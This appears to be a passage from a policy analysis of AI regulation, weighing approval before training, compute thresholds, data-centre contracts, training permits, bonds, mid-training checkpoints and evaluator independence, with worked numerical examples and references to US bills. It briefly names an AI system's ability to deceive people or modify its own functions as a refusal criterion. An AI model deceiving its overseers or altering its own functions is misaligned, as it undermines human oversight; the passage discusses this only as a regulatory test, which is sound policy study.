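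Before training, officials could look at how the developer's last model behaved and how quickly its abilities were improving. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, announces a bill to monitor how well the leading systems carry out AI research on their own, including systems that the public never sees. Such measurements would help less when a developer tried a new method than when the next model was a modest step beyond the last one.

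In the meantime, lawmakers use computing power as a rough measure of danger. This works badly if better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires officials to review the 10²⁶ threshold every two years but allows them only to raise it, so only Congress could lower it to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

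### Pressure from data centres and contracts

Developers such as Anthropic commit to computing power long in advance, so a regulator that rules before training may still be ruling after the money is committed. Suppose that in the worked example the developer has already committed the 1 that training costs and can't use the computing power for anything else. Refusing at the start is then worth −1 instead of 0, while training at a 30% risk is still worth −1 + 1.89r. Training now looks at least as good as refusing, however rarely the regulator refuses dangerous models, so the early contract has recreated the distortion that approval before training was meant to prevent.

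The distortion is much larger in a general pause than when a regulator refuses a single training run, because after a single refusal the developer can reuse the chips. The Sanders–Casar bill begins with a general pause, so its sponsors may meet stronger resistance from lenders and suppliers than a regulator that ruled on one run at a time would.

Lawmakers could respond by moving the approval point even earlier. In March, Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Landes cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed, but the voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

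While a data centre is still being planned, the developer has less to lose, but the regulator also knows less. The plans reveal almost nothing about whether a model trained there three years later will be dangerous, and the building could also be used to serve customers or do scientific work. It might be better to require developers' contracts to include a right to cancel if a government refuses the training run. Suppliers would charge for that right, so developers would pay for some of the risk in advance.

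### What a training permit promises

Requiring approval before training could weaken the later decision on whether the model may be used. A company that trains a model with the government's permission will expect to be allowed to use it, and the agency would have a stake in its own earlier approval, which is what worried Douglas.

Suppose that without an early gate the regulator would refuse 80% of the dangerous models it caught. At a 30% risk, each run would be worth about 0.51. If issuing a training permit made the regulator so reluctant to reverse itself that it refused only 40%, each permitted run would be worth −0.24. The early gate would make the system's net value negative unless it also stopped enough of the riskiest runs.

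The combined licence for nuclear plants reduces this problem by listing in advance the tests that the finished plant must pass. A training permit could do the same, but only for dangers that someone has thought of and knows how to test for. The permit should at least state that it gives the company no right to release the model, and a different official or panel could make the release decision. Officials in the same department would still share its reputation, though, so giving that decision to a separate agency would probably work better.

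### Both gates together

A second gate adds most when early reviewers can tell risky proposals from safer ones. Suppose that half of all proposed runs have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, which makes an average of 30%, and that the regulator refuses half the dangerous models it catches. The choices compare as follows:

| Policy | Value for each proposed run |
|---|---|
| Refuse every run at the start | 0 |
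| Allow every run and test afterwards | −0.06 |
| Stop the 50% runs at the start, then test the others after training | 0.66 |

Using both gates beats using a late gate alone unless the regulator refuses more than about 95% of the dangerous models it catches. Above that rate, even the 50% runs are marginally worth trying. If reviewers can't tell the two kinds of run apart, the early gate doesn't usefully sort them and delays everyone.

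### Refusal criteria fixed in advance

If a regulator decides beforehand which test results will lead to refusal, officials have less room to reinterpret the evidence once a model exists. The Sanders–Casar bill takes this approach with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. The weapons criterion seems fairly testable. The deception criterion is much broader, and a regulator might read it narrowly to save a valuable model.

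Companies have made promises of this sort themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed to stop or pause if a model outpaced their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to honour that commitment. OpenAI's pause in September is evidence against that claim, though the pause was partial and the company chose its terms. A company can also change its own criteria when they become expensive. Criteria in law are harder to change, but an agency can still amend them while finished projects await approval, as happened with the emergency-planning rule of 1987.

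Someone trustworthy also has to apply the criteria. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies that took payment from banks while giving top ratings to shaky mortgage securities. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, evaluators may still favor a developer so that it hires them again. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and charging the developers.

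### Making the developer bear the risk

A bond can strengthen an at-risk clause. In the worked example, a developer earns 2 from an approved model and loses 1 on a refused one, so it will train if it thinks the chance of approval is above one in three. If it also forfeited a bond of 2 on refusal, it would train only if it thought the chance was above three in five.

If the regulator refuses every dangerous model it catches, a run with a 30% risk has a 73% chance of approval and would still go ahead, while a run with a 50% risk has a 55% chance and would not. The bond therefore makes the developer act on what it privately knows about the danger, so officials don't have to guess at it. But if the regulator refuses only half the dangerous models it catches, the riskier run's chance of approval rises to almost 78%, and the bond no longer stops it.

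### Smaller steps

A regulator could also require developers to pause partway through training for testing. Suppose it tests each model when the developer has spent 0.2 of the training cost of 1, and catches half of the dangerous ones. The final tests catch most of the rest, so that, as before, only 10% of dangerous models escape detection. If the regulator refuses every model it catches at the checkpoint, a run with a 30% risk is worth 0.17 + 0.84r, where r now applies only to the final decision. Training is then worthwhile no matter how weak the regulator is at the final decision.

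Most of this gain comes from the assumption that officials are firm at the checkpoint. If they refuse the same share there as at the end, and never revisit the models they let through, the run is worth −1 + 2.01r, hardly more than it would be without a checkpoint. The money saved by stopping early matters little in itself. Smaller steps are useful if they make officials more willing to act, as they might when the developer has spent a fifth of the money and no customer has seen the model. Officials would also have less evidence at the checkpoint, because some of a model's abilities may not appear until late in training.

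Developers already use one model to help build the next. Lorica thinks it practical, in principle, to require an evaluation of an internal model before the developer uses it this way, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough. The evaluation would come after one model's training and before most of the spending on its successor. Officials would have a real model to test, and a developer that was refused approval could still sell that model if it was safe enough for customers. The developer would still resist if it feared that rivals would get ahead, so short reviews for every large developer would be easier to enforce than a long halt for one.
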